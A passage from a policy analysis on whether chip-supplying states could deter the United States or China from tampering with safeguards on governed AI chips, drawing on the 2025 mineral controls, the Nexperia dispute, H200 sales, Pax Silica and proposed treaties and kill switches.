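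Allies may have tolerated surveillance partly because they spy too. Germany's foreign intelligence service had worked with the NSA, and German media reported in 2014 that the service had recorded a call by Hillary Clinton when she was US secretary of state. Most of the surveillance also broke no specific promise between governments. An agreement on governed chips would contain such a promise, and other states would have limited their own AI programmes in return. Their governments would therefore find a penalty for breaking it easier to justify at home.

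Other differences make punishment less likely. The NSA's targets included allied leaders and citizens, and Snowden's documents left little doubt about who was responsible. If the United States secretly removed agreed limits from its own chips, allied voters might not see how this had harmed them, and inspectors would have weaker evidence. Washington would also have more at stake than it did in a dispute over routers or ASML's sales, so it would probably retaliate harder.

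The router interceptions are a discouraging and fairly direct precedent for a hidden weakness in exported chips. An agreement would make punishment somewhat more likely than it was in 2014, because tampering would be a breach and not just a grievance, especially if the compromised chips were still running in the suppliers' own ministries. But better proof alone would not change the outcome, since the proof in 2014 was already excellent.

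The record is a poorer guide to what allies would do if the United States broke the limits on its own chips to gain a lasting lead in AI. They did not face the prospect of becoming permanently weaker than their protector in any of the six disputes. That prospect might make them act while they still had leverage, or it might persuade them to stay on good terms with the likely winner. The Greenland dispute offers some support for the first possibility, since allies responded more firmly to threats to a vital interest than they had to spying. The Dutch decision to join Pax Silica in the same month as the model suspension fits the second.

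## China as the state that punishes and as the state that is caught

China cut supplies to the United States in 2025, which none of America's allies has done, and the United States made concessions. China used minerals because it makes few of the parts that other countries need for advanced AI chips. Over the five years to 2024, it produced on average 98% of the world's primary gallium, 94% of its germanium and 82% of its tungsten (Teer, *Tech War 2.0*, 2025). It also refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, lasers and electronics (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026).

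### The mineral controls of 2025

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023, and in December 2024 it banned sales of both metals, and of antimony, to the United States. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China extended licensing to exports of seven rare earths, and the magnets that contain them, to every country. Two of these, dysprosium and terbium, go into the high-performance magnets in electric cars and missiles.

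Officials issued the licences slowly. In May, China exported about three-quarters fewer rare-earth magnets than a year earlier. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week because it had run out of magnets, and Suzuki stopped making one of its models in Japan.

The two governments agreed in May to lower their tariffs, and the American rate on most Chinese goods fell from 145% to 30%. When magnets still did not arrive, Washington blocked sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted that ban in July as magnet shipments recovered. That month it also said Nvidia could again sell China the H20, a chip it had blocked in April, and it later asked for 15% of the revenue from those sales.

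The truce broke down in the autumn. On 29 September the US Commerce Department issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended American export restrictions to any company at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. On 9 October China added five more rare earths to its controls and, for the first time, claimed authority over goods made abroad. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export certain magnets and coating materials if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, or if it had used Chinese technology to make them. Chinese officials would decide case by case whether to license anything meant for making logic chips at 14 nm or finer, advanced memory chips, or the machines that produce them.

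The October rules would therefore have reached foreign chips through the factories and equipment that make them. A Japanese company selling magnets for a lithography machine might have needed permission from Beijing. Teer points out that this closely copied the extraterritorial reach of American controls, such as the foreign direct product rule.

Trump threatened a further 100% tariff, then met Xi in South Korea on 30 October. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year and halved one of its tariffs. China suspended the October controls for a year and its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 November 2026. China's April licensing rules remain in force.

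China has since renewed both suspensions for shorter periods. On 9 November 2026, it extended the pause on the October controls by two months, to 10 January 2027, while the two sides negotiated a longer trade deal (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). Later that month it extended the other suspension to 27 January, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*.

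### Whether Beijing would punish tampering

Teer credits the mineral shortages with forcing Washington to bargain over controls it had called non-negotiable. The sequence of events supports this, but there were other pressures. Falling share prices had already made the tariffs unpopular, and Nvidia lobbied hard for its Chinese sales. Teer also thinks Trump had little personal interest in containing Chinese technology, so these concessions may have been easy for him to make. Washington kept the ban on EUV machines and most of its controls on chipmaking equipment. The episode is good evidence that a state can force concessions from a great power that depends on it, but weaker evidence that the great power would give up something it valued as highly as a lead in AI.

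The supplier's inequality, V > L + r × R, shows China's reasons for acting. Its lost sales, L, were small because these minerals are, according to Teer, barely profitable or even unprofitable to produce. China does not need American protection, so R does not include the loss of that protection, which weighs most heavily on Taiwan. V would probably be larger for China than for any other party to an agreement on governed chips, since China would be the main loser if the United States cheated. Drezner's theory also suggests that China would act, because it holds that an adversary will accept losses if the other side loses more.

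Suppose the United States would gain 10 by tampering, inspectors would catch it half the time, and China would then impose a loss of 40 with probability 0.8. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.8 × 40 = 16, which exceeds the gain of 10 and is enough to deter tampering even if no ally did anything.

China's use of its minerals in ordinary trade disputes weakens them as a deterrent to tampering. If the United States faced a 40% chance of a loss of 40 when it tampered and a 30% chance of the same loss when it didn't, tampering would add only (0.4 − 0.3) × 40 = 4 to the expected loss. A threat that Beijing renews every two months in tariff negotiations gives Washington little extra reason to keep a separate promise about chips. Allies might also doubt China if it reported a violation, because it has already accused the H20 of containing a backdoor without proving it.

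A mineral cut would also do different damage from a chip embargo. It would hurt carmakers and weapons manufacturers first, which a government intent on a secret lead in AI might tolerate for some months. The United States is also trying to shorten the time it remains vulnerable to such a cut. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price. According to Teer, Beijing has been more careful with Europe, keeping the harm just below the level that would push European governments into an all-out search for other suppliers.

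### Nexperia and the risks for a mid-sized state

In the same autumn, the Dutch government acted against Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen that the Chinese company Wingtech has owned since 2019. China retaliated within days. Nexperia makes simple chips, often costing a few cents each, that carmakers use in large numbers.

On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked a 1952 law that no government had used before. He feared that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production capacity to China. The order barred Nexperia and its 30 entities worldwide from changing their assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. An Amsterdam court suspended Zhang a few days later. The Affiliates Rule had come out the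 day before the order. It threatened to restrict Nexperia because Wingtech was on the American blacklist, though the Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

On 4 October, China banned Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting. Nexperia made its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, but about 70% of its shipments left from a plant in Dongguan that cut, packaged and tested the chips. Honda stopped production at a Mexican factory in late October and reduced it in the United States and Canada. Other carmakers warned that they had only weeks of stock. Nexperia's Dutch headquarters then stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, so each half of the company was withholding what the other needed.

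China began to allow some exports in November, after the Trump–Xi summit, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it. But the dispute over the company remains unsettled in the courts. Nexperia is suing Wingtech, Zhang and its own Chinese arm for an estimated $2 billion (Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026)). Wingtech rejects the claim and accuses the managers appointed by the Dutch court of discriminating against Chinese investors (Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026)).

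On 11 November 2026, the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that fines could reach €300 million, and that Wingtech says the ruling has no legal effect in China. A Dongguan court had already frozen Nexperia assets worth 2.14 billion yuan. Nexperia has in practice split in two. The Chinese arm has found Chinese wafer suppliers and expects its three main product lines to have a fully domestic supply chain by the end of 2026. The Dutch arm is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

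This case could discourage a supplier from punishing a great power. China retaliated within four days, whereas Mertens found a predicted risk of retaliation of about 12% within a year for weaker states challenging much stronger ones. Much of the damage fell on German and Japanese carmakers, so the Dutch came under pressure from friendly countries as well as from China. Suspending the order did not restore the old supply chain. The Dutch also had American help, which they would lack in a dispute with the United States. Washington raised Nexperia in its own talks with China, and the White House announced that exports from the Chinese plants would resume.

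### What Chinese chipmakers still buy abroad

China would have less to lose than the United States if it were caught tampering, because other countries already refuse to sell China much of what it wants. But what it can still buy matters a great deal.

China's chipmakers rely most on ASML's immersion DUV machines, which print through a thin layer of water to produce finer patterns. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) estimates that Chinese buyers bought about 90 of these machines in 2024, 70% of those ASML sold, and that China now has several hundred. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, uses them to make chips that TSMC would print with EUV. To do this, SMIC exposes the most demanding layers two, three or four times (multi-patterning), which takes one and a half to two times as many machine hours per wafer and creates more defects.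 SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's, and as few as 20% of the chips may work.

These machines need specialised maintenance about every six months. If the due dates are spread evenly, half of the machines would be overdue three months after ASML withdrew its engineers, and all of them after six. Output would probably fall more slowly, because Chinese technicians could do some of the maintenance. Teer notes that a servicing ban would take capacity offline only until Chinese companies learned to run the machines without ASML.

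Chinese substitutes have arrived sooner than some forecasters expected. In June 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted commercial-scale production of Chinese immersion DUV machines in the mid-2030s (ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026)). A month later, The Straits Times reported that the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna had begun making them and planned to produce about five in 2026 and twenty in 2027 (*China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026)). The first five were soon being tested in chip factories (DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026)).

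The forecast may still prove roughly right about commercial scale. Twenty machines would be less than a quarter of what China bought from ASML in 2024, and at twenty a year, replacing a fleet of 300 would take fifteen years. A source told Reuters that the machines remained far from matching ASML's. SMEE, whose engineers contributed to Aishengna's work, says that more than 90% of the key components in its own machines for printing wafers are Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). But *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese companies supply under 1% of the photoresist that immersion machines need. A factory that used only Chinese machines would still have to buy this coating abroad, mostly from Japan.

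EUV is further off. China has a prototype, but an analyst cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* says the work is at about the stage ASML had reached some fifteen years before chipmakers first used EUV in volume production. China may move faster than ASML did because it knows the method works.

Memory is the more immediate shortage. In October 2026, China's largest memory maker, CXMT, planned to start limited production of HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, within two months. Only 20–30% of its chips worked, against about 70% at SK Hynix, according to Reuters figures in Popa (2026), *CXMT to start AI memory production*. If 25% worked, CXMT would have to make 2.8 times as many chips as SK Hynix to get the same number of working ones. Chinese AI chip companies have been buying memory through unofficial channels, sometimes at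 several times the normal price, and several raised their own prices by 20–50% in September. Huawei sells chips with high-bandwidth memory but does not name the memory's maker, and no Chinese company yet produces such memory in volume (Downing, 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year*).

| Input | Foreign supply in late 2026 | Chinese substitute | What suppliers could still take away |
|---|---|---|---|
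| EUV machines | None | Prototype | Nothing |
| Immersion DUV machines | Less advanced models | About five in 2026 | New machines |
| DUV servicing and parts | Available to many factories | Some local expertise | Much of the existing output, within months |
| Photoresist for immersion machines | Available | Under 1% of supply | Most production, once stocks run out |
| High-bandwidth memory | Restricted since December 2024 | Limited production starting | Little, except by stopping smuggling |
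| Chip-design software | Available again since July 2025 | Partial | New designs, over time |
| Nvidia's H200 | Licensed, but shipments have stopped | Huawei and others | Future deliveries, if they resume |

### Spent leverage

A penalty that suppliers have already imposed gives the target no reason to behave, because it will bear the loss whether it tampers or not. If they have already used up a share u of the damage they could do, only the rest can deter, and the condition becomes

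**d × a × (1 − u) × C > G**

With the original numbers (d = 0.5, C = 100, G = 10), if nothing has been spent, deterrence requires more than a 20% chance that suppliers will act. If half has been spent, the threshold rises to 40%. If 80% has been spent, the expected loss only equals the gain, even if suppliers are certain to act.

Each round of export controls has left China with less that other states could still cut off. China lost access to EUV machines in 2019, to the most advanced American chips, equipment and expertise in 2022, to some Dutch and Japanese equipment in 2023, and to some high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. According to the Atlantic Council, hundreds of engineers suddenly left Chinese chip companies, including CXMT, after the 2022 controls.

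The withdrawal of American engineers shows how such a penalty becomes less effective. It was a shock in 2022, but by 2026 CXMT earned 10% of global revenue from DRAM, the ordinary memory from which high-bandwidth memory is built. The United States could not deter the company by threatening to withdraw the engineers again.

These controls may still have been worthwhile. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that they have kept Chinese chip production at 1–2% of the capacity of the American-led supply chain, and a state with less computing power may gain less from cheating. But the controls were meant to slow China down whatever it did, and that purpose conflicts with deterring one particular violation. China also has less to fear from American retaliation when it withholds minerals, because it has already lost access to so much.

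Suppliers that have used up their leverage by imposing an export control can regain it by lifting the control, since they can then threaten to reimpose it. An agreement on governed chips might restore leverage on a large scale if it opened sales to China in return for safeguards.

### What the H200 sales restored

The H200 sales are a small trial of that idea, although Washington approved them for commercial and diplomatic reasons. Trump agreed in December 2025 to allow sales of the chip, which is far more powerful than the H20, and the Commerce Department began considering applications individually in January 2026. About ten Chinese companies received approval, and the chips were subject to a 25% tariff as they passed through the United States.

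Few chips arrived at first. Jeffrey Kessler, the US export controls chief, told Congress in July that the quantity was "trivial" (ChinaTechNews.com's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). China let in the first deliveries under its own import licences in August but required buyers to keep most of their allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of the H200 and related chips in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them and gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

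About 600,000 H200s were by then waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has roughly the same computing power as an H100. If China had about 15% of the world's 15 million H100 equivalents in January, the waiting chips would have increased its total computing power by about a quarter, so a threat to stop deliveries on that scale would have been serious.

Suppose that earlier controls had used up 70% of what suppliers could do to China, and that regular H200 sales restored 20 percentage points. The chance of action needed for deterrence would fall from 67% to 40%, and would return to 67% when the sales stopped. The sales would give Washington this leverage only if China relied on them, and Beijing was in effect refusing to do so by restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology.

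The import limits may have unintentionally led Chinese companies to keep more chips in foreign data centres, in Malaysia for example. Governments could order the operators of those data centres to switch the chips off, whereas chips on the mainland would keep working after a supply cut.

### The two offenders compared

Suppliers have more left to withhold from the United States than from China, but they are more willing to act against China. American companies can still buy the newest processors, memory and machines, so nearly all of C is available against the United States. Against China, perhaps 30 of the original 100 remains. But the Dutch and Japanese governments have already shown that they will restrict sales to China. According to The Straits Times, China provided only about 16% of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026, so a further cut would be less expensive than it once was.

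If suppliers would act against the United States with a probability of 0.1 and against China with a probability of 0.8, and inspectors would catch either half the time, the expected losses are

**United States: 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 5**

**China: 0.5 × 0.8 × 30 = 12**

If tampering gained each state 10, China would be deterred but the United States would not. However, the 0.8 probability of a servicing ban may be too high. After the Nexperia dispute, a Dutch government would expect China to respond to a ban by withholding minerals or basic chips, and even the United States gave way to that kind of pressure in 2025. At a probability of 0.6, China's expected loss would fall to 9, which is less than the gain, so China would no longer be deterred.

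Tampering might also be less likely to be detected in China. TSMC and the Korean memory makers have records that could expose tampering with American chips, but a growing share of Chinese chips comes from Chinese factories whose records Beijing controls. ASML's maintenance visits might give foreigners some idea of how much those factories produce, but not of whether the finished chips have working safeguards. Foreigners would lose even this information about production if ASML's engineers were withdrawn.

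Most of the remaining 30 probably lies in servicing and photoresist. The American Enterprise Institute wants allies to stop servicing the machines in China that can now make advanced chips, and the MATCH Act would press them to do so. If they stopped, and this used up 20 of the 30, suppliers could threaten a further loss of at most 10. With a one-half chance of detection, China's expected loss from tampering could not exceed 5, which would be too little to deter it, however determined the suppliers were.

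## Whether suppliers could commit themselves in advance

A supplier government that learned of tampering would have to decide how to respond while Washington threatened it, its own exporters objected and experts disputed the evidence. It might do better to fix the penalty years earlier, before those pressures existed. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a party to a dispute can gain by giving up its freedom to back down, because the other side then has less reason to threaten it.

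Fixing the penalty together could also reduce each supplier's losses. In the earlier example, a supplier acting alone lost K = 8 to uphold a rule worth V = 10. Suppose half of that loss came from lost sales and half from expected American retaliation. If four suppliers acted together and Washington had to divide the same retaliation among them, each would lose 4 in sales and 1 from retaliation, for a total of 5. Washington would also know the penalty for tampering in advance.

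Buck-passing would still be a problem. If one refusal was enough and three suppliers were certain to refuse, the fourth could stay out, enjoy the benefit and avoid the loss of 5. A treaty would have to set a penalty of more than 5 for breaking its terms, and the other members would have to be willing to impose it.

### An earlier automatic penalty

The United States has tried automatic penalties in nuclear policy. A 1994 law required the president to sanction any country that tested a nuclear weapon, other than the five recognised nuclear powers. India tested weapons on 11 May 1998, and President Clinton imposed the sanctions two days later. Pakistan saw this and still tested its own weapons before the end of the month.

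In July, about two months after the sanctions began, Congress exempted credit for farm exports because American wheat growers were about to lose sales to Pakistan. In October it let the president waive most of the other sanctions for a year. The law had made the government act at once, but it did not deter either country. The United States was also far stronger than the states it was punishing. A Dutch or South Korean government punishing the United States would face pressure from its own exporters and from the country that protects it.

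### A treaty among middle powers

*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a binding treaty that could begin without the United States or China. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, so it would cover chip tampering only as a way of evading that ban. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them.

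Each forbidden step in AI research would trigger a penalty set in advance. The penalties would start with tighter export controls and rise through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation. All members would impose each penalty together, which would spread any retaliation among them. In extreme cases, members could treat dangerous research as an imminent attack and claim a right of self-defence.

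The treaty would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of both world GDP and world population. Governments could therefore sign early without provoking a superpower or taking on heavy burdens before the coalition was large enough to exert pressure.

Neither threshold requires a chokepoint state to join. India, Britain, France, Italy, Canada, Brazil, Spain, Mexico, Australia and Indonesia could do little damage to American chip supply, but together they have roughly 22% of world GDP and more than a quarter of the world's people, enough to bring the treaty into force. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could do the most damage, but they could not bring it into force by themselves because they have only about 7% of GDP and under 3% of the population.

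Those ten could stop buying American AI services, refuse to host American data centres and restrict exports of some minerals. Losing so many customers would reduce American AI companies' income and eventually their investment. But it would also free the chips that had served those customers, and a government trying to exploit a secret lead could use them itself. At a one-half chance of detection, even punishment that was certain to follow detection would not deter the United States if the harm from these measures were less than twice its gain from tampering.

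Even if South Korea were the only chokepoint state to join and withhold its supplies, the United States would after a year have only about half the computing power it had expected, on the earlier estimate. The treaty could make such a state's membership a condition of taking effect by adding a third threshold, such as a share of the world's high-bandwidth memory or EUV machines. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had a similar rule, and could take effect only once the industrialised countries that had ratified it accounted for 55% of that group's 1990 emissions. After the United States withdrew, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which ratified it in 2004 after the EU had backed its bid to join the World Trade Organization. South Korea could ask for a similar reward for joining, or for compensation for its lost memory sales.

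Washington could also offer individual members private deals to leave the coalition. Supporters of the treaty have suggested very heavy penalties for defectors, but they accept that the coalition would stay together only if its governments were deeply convinced of the danger from superintelligence. They also expect that a superpower close to building superintelligence might tolerate complete economic isolation. This seriously limits deterrence, because a state would have the strongest reason to tamper at that point.

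### When a leading state is the violator

In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, the council of the United States and China could take new action only if both agreed. The United States could therefore block a surprise inspection of its own data centres or a finding that it had cheated. The draft gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint, five days to explain, and 24 hours to admit inspectors after the council approves an inspection, but these deadlines would achieve little if that state could veto the inspection.

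The draft's export rules might avoid this problem. States outside the agreement would normally get no AI chips or chipmaking machines. Members could normally buy chips, but each transfer of chipmaking machines would need the council's unanimous approval. If China suspected the United States of tampering, it could withhold its consent, and ASML could not lawfully send a machine to Arizona, even if the council had never found the United States guilty. China might be able to stop chip deliveries too, because the agreement's technical body would have to authorise them and either council member could veto that body's decisions.

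The agreement would then require the Dutch government to stop ASML from shipping, so the government would not have to announce a penalty of its own against the United States, its protector. Washington could still press it to let ASML ship, but the Dutch would have a better reason to refuse, because allowing the shipments would break the agreement.

The same veto would be easy to abuse. China could hold up American machines over tariffs, and the United States could do the same to China. Delays imposed for unrelated reasons would not deter tampering.

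When the council is deadlocked, the draft lets any member act alone on credible evidence. These "Protective Actions" could include cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres, but only as a last resort, normally after trade restrictions and other measures. Members would promise not to retaliate against a measured Protective Action. This promise seems to protect a state that bombs a data centre but not one that stops selling lithography machines, because the draft treats trade restrictions as an earlier step. Extending the promise to cover supply cuts would be a simple improvement, though a state that had already broken the agreement might break this promise too.

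Scher and colleagues would let other states with leverage over AI join the council, but under the unanimity rule each new member would add another veto. The council could instead exclude the accused state from voting. If the United States and China were the only members, China alone would then judge accusations against the United States, so the change would work only if several suppliers had seats.

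Taiwan would be a further difficulty, because many governments do not recognise it as a state that can sign treaties. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangement, in which Taiwan follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty without being a member and accepts inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. If the United States were then accused of tampering, Taiwan, the supplier able to do the fastest damage, would be taking part through an agreement with the accused country.

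### What Pax Silica binds its members to do

An organisation linking most of these suppliers, Pax Silica, already exists, but the United States leads it. Seven countries, including Japan and South Korea, signed its declaration when Washington launched it in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026 (Kertai 2026, *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*). The Netherlands and the European Commission joined on 23 June 2026 (Gore-Langton 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). Taiwan had been invited but had not signed by then (Tom's Hardware, *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*).

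Pax Silica's members promised very little. The *Pax Silica Declaration* says they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to AI technology, reduce excessive dependencies and cooperate on investment security. It has no inspections, deadlines, penalties or procedure for complaints against a member. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* quotes a Commission statement that the declaration is "not legally binding" and reports that it leaves EU export controls unchanged. Shortly before joining, the Commission was still planning to ask Washington to confirm that it would guarantee the EU's access to advanced chips.

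The original text of the Pax Silica declaration, as reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, was about outsiders. It refers to the practices of "third countries" and to control by "countries or entities of concern". The version on the Lithuanian government's website omits both phrases and refers more generally to protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control". A hidden weakness in American chips would fit that description, so a supplier could quote the declaration against Washington, but no member would have to act.

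The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026) gives economic security, investment and jobs as the country's reasons for joining. Ministers also hoped that membership would help them argue against the MATCH Act, but the Dutch did not join to gain power over the United States. Yet in late May, Gore-Langton writes, the same government blocked an American takeover of Solvinity, which runs the country's DigiD login system, because it feared that US law could be used to reach Dutch data. This suggests that the Dutch might respond to a hidden weakness in the chips by removing them from their ministries, which would protect the Dutch without a supply cut.

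Opinions differ on whom the group could coerce. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some observers see it as a club whose members could enforce chokepoints, though the US State Department has always presented it as more about AI than semiconductors. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reports that France called it an attempt to colonise Europe. Regular meetings might one day make it easier for the suppliers to coordinate against the United States, but US officials would also attend them.

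So far the group has been quicker to add projects than obligations. By early December 2026, the United States and nine partners had also signed the San Francisco Declaration. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) mentions a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million cargo-checking project in Panama, but says it is unclear how members will pay for or monitor these commitments.

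### Remote disabling and kill switches

Suppliers could also build a way to impose the penalty into the equipment. ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable EUV machines remotely in case of a hostile takeover. The Dutch government might want the same power over machines in Arizona, but it would need the legal authority to order a shutdown. ASML's customers would also have to accept the risk, which they might do because no other company sells EUV machines. The US government would probably respond by spending heavily to develop a replacement.

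Forethought suggests that allies should demand kill switches on American data centres at a late stage, once governments have recognised how powerful AI is becoming. The switches would protect a bargain in which the allies supplied chips in return for access to American AI. If the United States withdrew that access, the allies could destroy the data centres. The essay credits the AI Futures Project with the idea and mentions a variant in which the United States puts its data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as space.

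The main weakness of a supply cut is that installed chips keep running, and a kill switch would stop them. If American computing power would otherwise double every nine months, disabling half of it would immediately do as much damage as nine months without any new chips. But a switch inside the chip might fail when it was needed, because a state that had secretly defeated the chip's location reporting might have defeated the switch too.

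Allies could avoid relying on the chip by threatening to destroy the data centres from outside, but carrying out the threat would mean attacking a nuclear power. Forethought advises middle powers to keep nuclear forces capable of striking back, as leverage for a later stage of its plan. None of the four main chip suppliers has nuclear weapons, so the United States would have good reason to doubt that a supplier such as the Netherlands would bomb American data centres over a breach of a chip agreement.

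Scher and colleagues mention some less violent options but leave them out of their draft. Chips could stop working unless several countries regularly renewed their licences. This would still rely on the chips' own security, but the allies would only have to withhold approval. A state could also place some of its data centres in other countries, which could seize them if it withdrew from the agreement. Seizing an American data centre in Japan, for example, would take a court order and police officers, and tampering with the chips would not prevent it.

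### False alarms and escalation

An automatic penalty would also take effect when the evidence was wrong. Suppose inspectors falsely accuse an honest state in one year out of fifty. Over ten years, the chance of at least one false accusation is

**1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18**

If a second, independent body with an equally low rate of false accusations had to confirm the accusation, the chance would fall to about 0.4%. However, more cheating would also go unpunished. If each body detects half of all tampering, both will detect it only a quarter of the time, so the chance of supplier action needed for deterrence in the original example would rise from 20% to 40%. Allies deciding case by case might not reach 40%, but a reliable automatic penalty could. The agreement could therefore require stronger proof if the penalty were more certain.

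The type of penalty also matters. Suppliers that halt deliveries by mistake can resume them, though they may have lost customers. Destroying a data centre is irreversible, and even a temporary shutdown could interrupt hospitals and banks that depend on it. A hacker who gained control of a kill switch could cause the same harm even if no one had been accused of tampering.

The United States might respond with automatic penalties of its own. A faulty inspection could then set off a supply cut, American tariffs and further restrictions before either side had checked the evidence. Suppliers could reduce this danger by starting with small penalties and allowing time for an appeal, but each delay would help a state that needed only a few months' advantage.

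### Three tests for each design

An advance commitment will deter the United States only if the suppliers sign it and the United States believes they would carry it out. If the commitment depends on inspecting American chips or installing switches in them, the United States also has to accept it.

| Design | Would suppliers sign? | Would they carry it out? | Would the United States accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
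| Middle-power treaty | Unlikely without compensation for lost sales | Perhaps, if defectors faced real penalties | Probably not at first, though the treaty could start without it |
| Agreement led by the United States and China | Probably, if both leaders pressed them | More likely for export rules than for sanctions, which the accused could veto | Possibly, because it would keep a veto and could check China |
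| Pax Silica | Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands have signed | It contains no penalty to carry out | Yes, it leads the group |
| Remote disabling of lithography machines | Plausible against an invader, unlikely against American factories | Unlikely, since it would mean sabotaging a customer | Only while it had no other source of machines |
| Allied kill switches on American data centres | Doubtful, because of the risk of war | Very unlikely if it meant an attack, more likely if licences simply lapsed | Almost certainly not, unless China accepted the same |

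The United States has no reason to accept a penalty that applies only to itself. It might accept one in exchange for an agreement that also restrained China, especially if foreign buyers would otherwise distrust American chips. The penalty would have to apply only to a narrowly defined offence and end once inspectors confirmed that the violation had been fixed.

Suppliers could apply the principle behind the draft agreement's export rules on a smaller scale by making deliveries depend on regular approval. For example, South Korea could license memory exports for six months at a time and renew each licence only if inspectors certified that the buyer's country was keeping its chip safeguards intact. Similar licences for Chinese buyers would make the rule easier for Washington to accept. If the inspectors withheld a certificate, deliveries would stop without a new decision in Seoul. A trade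 minister under American pressure could still renew the licence, but would have to sign the exemption and explain it to parliament.
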